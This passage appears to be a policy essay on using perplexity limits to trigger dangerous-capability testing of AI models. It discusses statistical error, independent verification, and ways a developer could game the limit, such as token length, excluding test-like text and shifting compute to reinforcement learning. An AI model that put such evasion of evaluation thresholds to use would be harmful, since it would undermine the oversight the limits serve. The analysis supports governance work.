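Dangerous knowledge in a narrow field might hardly affect perplexity. If one token in every 1,000 of the test text is about virology, and a model improves its log-perplexity on those tokens from 2.0 to 1.0, its overall log-perplexity falls by only 0.001. If the test text is OpenAI's internal code, the score probably won't change. Brundage and colleagues warn that a model trained on specialised data may be dangerous despite poor general scores. The revoked US executive order allowed for this by setting a limit of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousandth of its general limit.

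A general score gives better warning of dangers that nobody has thought to test for, which thresholds for specific abilities can't cover. OpenAI, for example, did not predict what its model at 0.76 would do in mathematics. If a model's perplexity is far below that of any earlier model, a developer has good reason to expect surprises even if the model has passed every specific test. This is the best argument for adding a general limit to the existing thresholds.

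### Where the limit would go, and who would check it

As with tests of dangerous abilities, nobody has enough experience of borderline models to choose the number by the usual standard-setting methods. Developers would have to set the limit relative to known models, for example by agreeing to go no more than 0.03 below the best current model until monitoring improves. Small steps add up, however, which is also the weakness of Glass's suggestion that educators should judge change. Pachocki's milestone is meant to prevent this, but it can do so only if it is demanding and does not change as developers approach it.

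Random error would probably be a minor problem. If the test text consists of 400 unrelated files and a model's log-perplexity has a standard deviation of 0.2 across files, the standard error is 0.2 / √400 = 0.01 and the 95% interval is about 0.04 wide. That is twice the width of OpenAI's forecast range, but a larger sample would shrink it. The error also matters less when two models are tested on the same files, because their log-perplexities tend to be high on the same ones. A systematic error, such as one caused by an unrepresentative choice of text, would not shrink with more files.

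Perplexity needs very little elicitation, which is an advantage over tests of dangerous abilities. A tester does not have to find the best prompt or choose the number of attempts. Developers also measure perplexity throughout pre-training, so they could stop a run at the limit instead of finding out afterwards that they had passed it.

But a developer could keep its score above the limit while making the model more capable. A model scoring 0.69 would be past a limit of 0.70, but longer tokens could raise its reported score to about 0.73 unless the rule used bits per byte. The developer could also exclude the kind of text that appears in the test from its training data. More simply, it could spend less on pre-training and more on reinforcement learning. This would be legal and perhaps profitable, and would make perplexity a worse guide to ability for the reason Goodhart gave. Pachocki admits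 that the boundary between the stages of training is already blurring, so developers could also disagree about which version of a model to measure.

To check the scores, an outside evaluator would need test text that no developer had trained on and access to the model from the end of pre-training. The evaluator would also have to confirm that the developer had built its product from that model, not a stronger one. OpenAI's internal code can't serve as the common test in the long run because OpenAI controls it and outsiders can't check how representative it is. A secret collection of text held by an independent body, with separate scores for code, biology and other fields, would be better, although someone would have to keep replacing the text as it leaked or aged.

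Current evidence supports using perplexity to trigger further testing, as Magic does with LiveCodeBench, with a cautious cutoff that any developer can calculate. It does not support treating a perplexity above the cutoff as proof that a model is safe.
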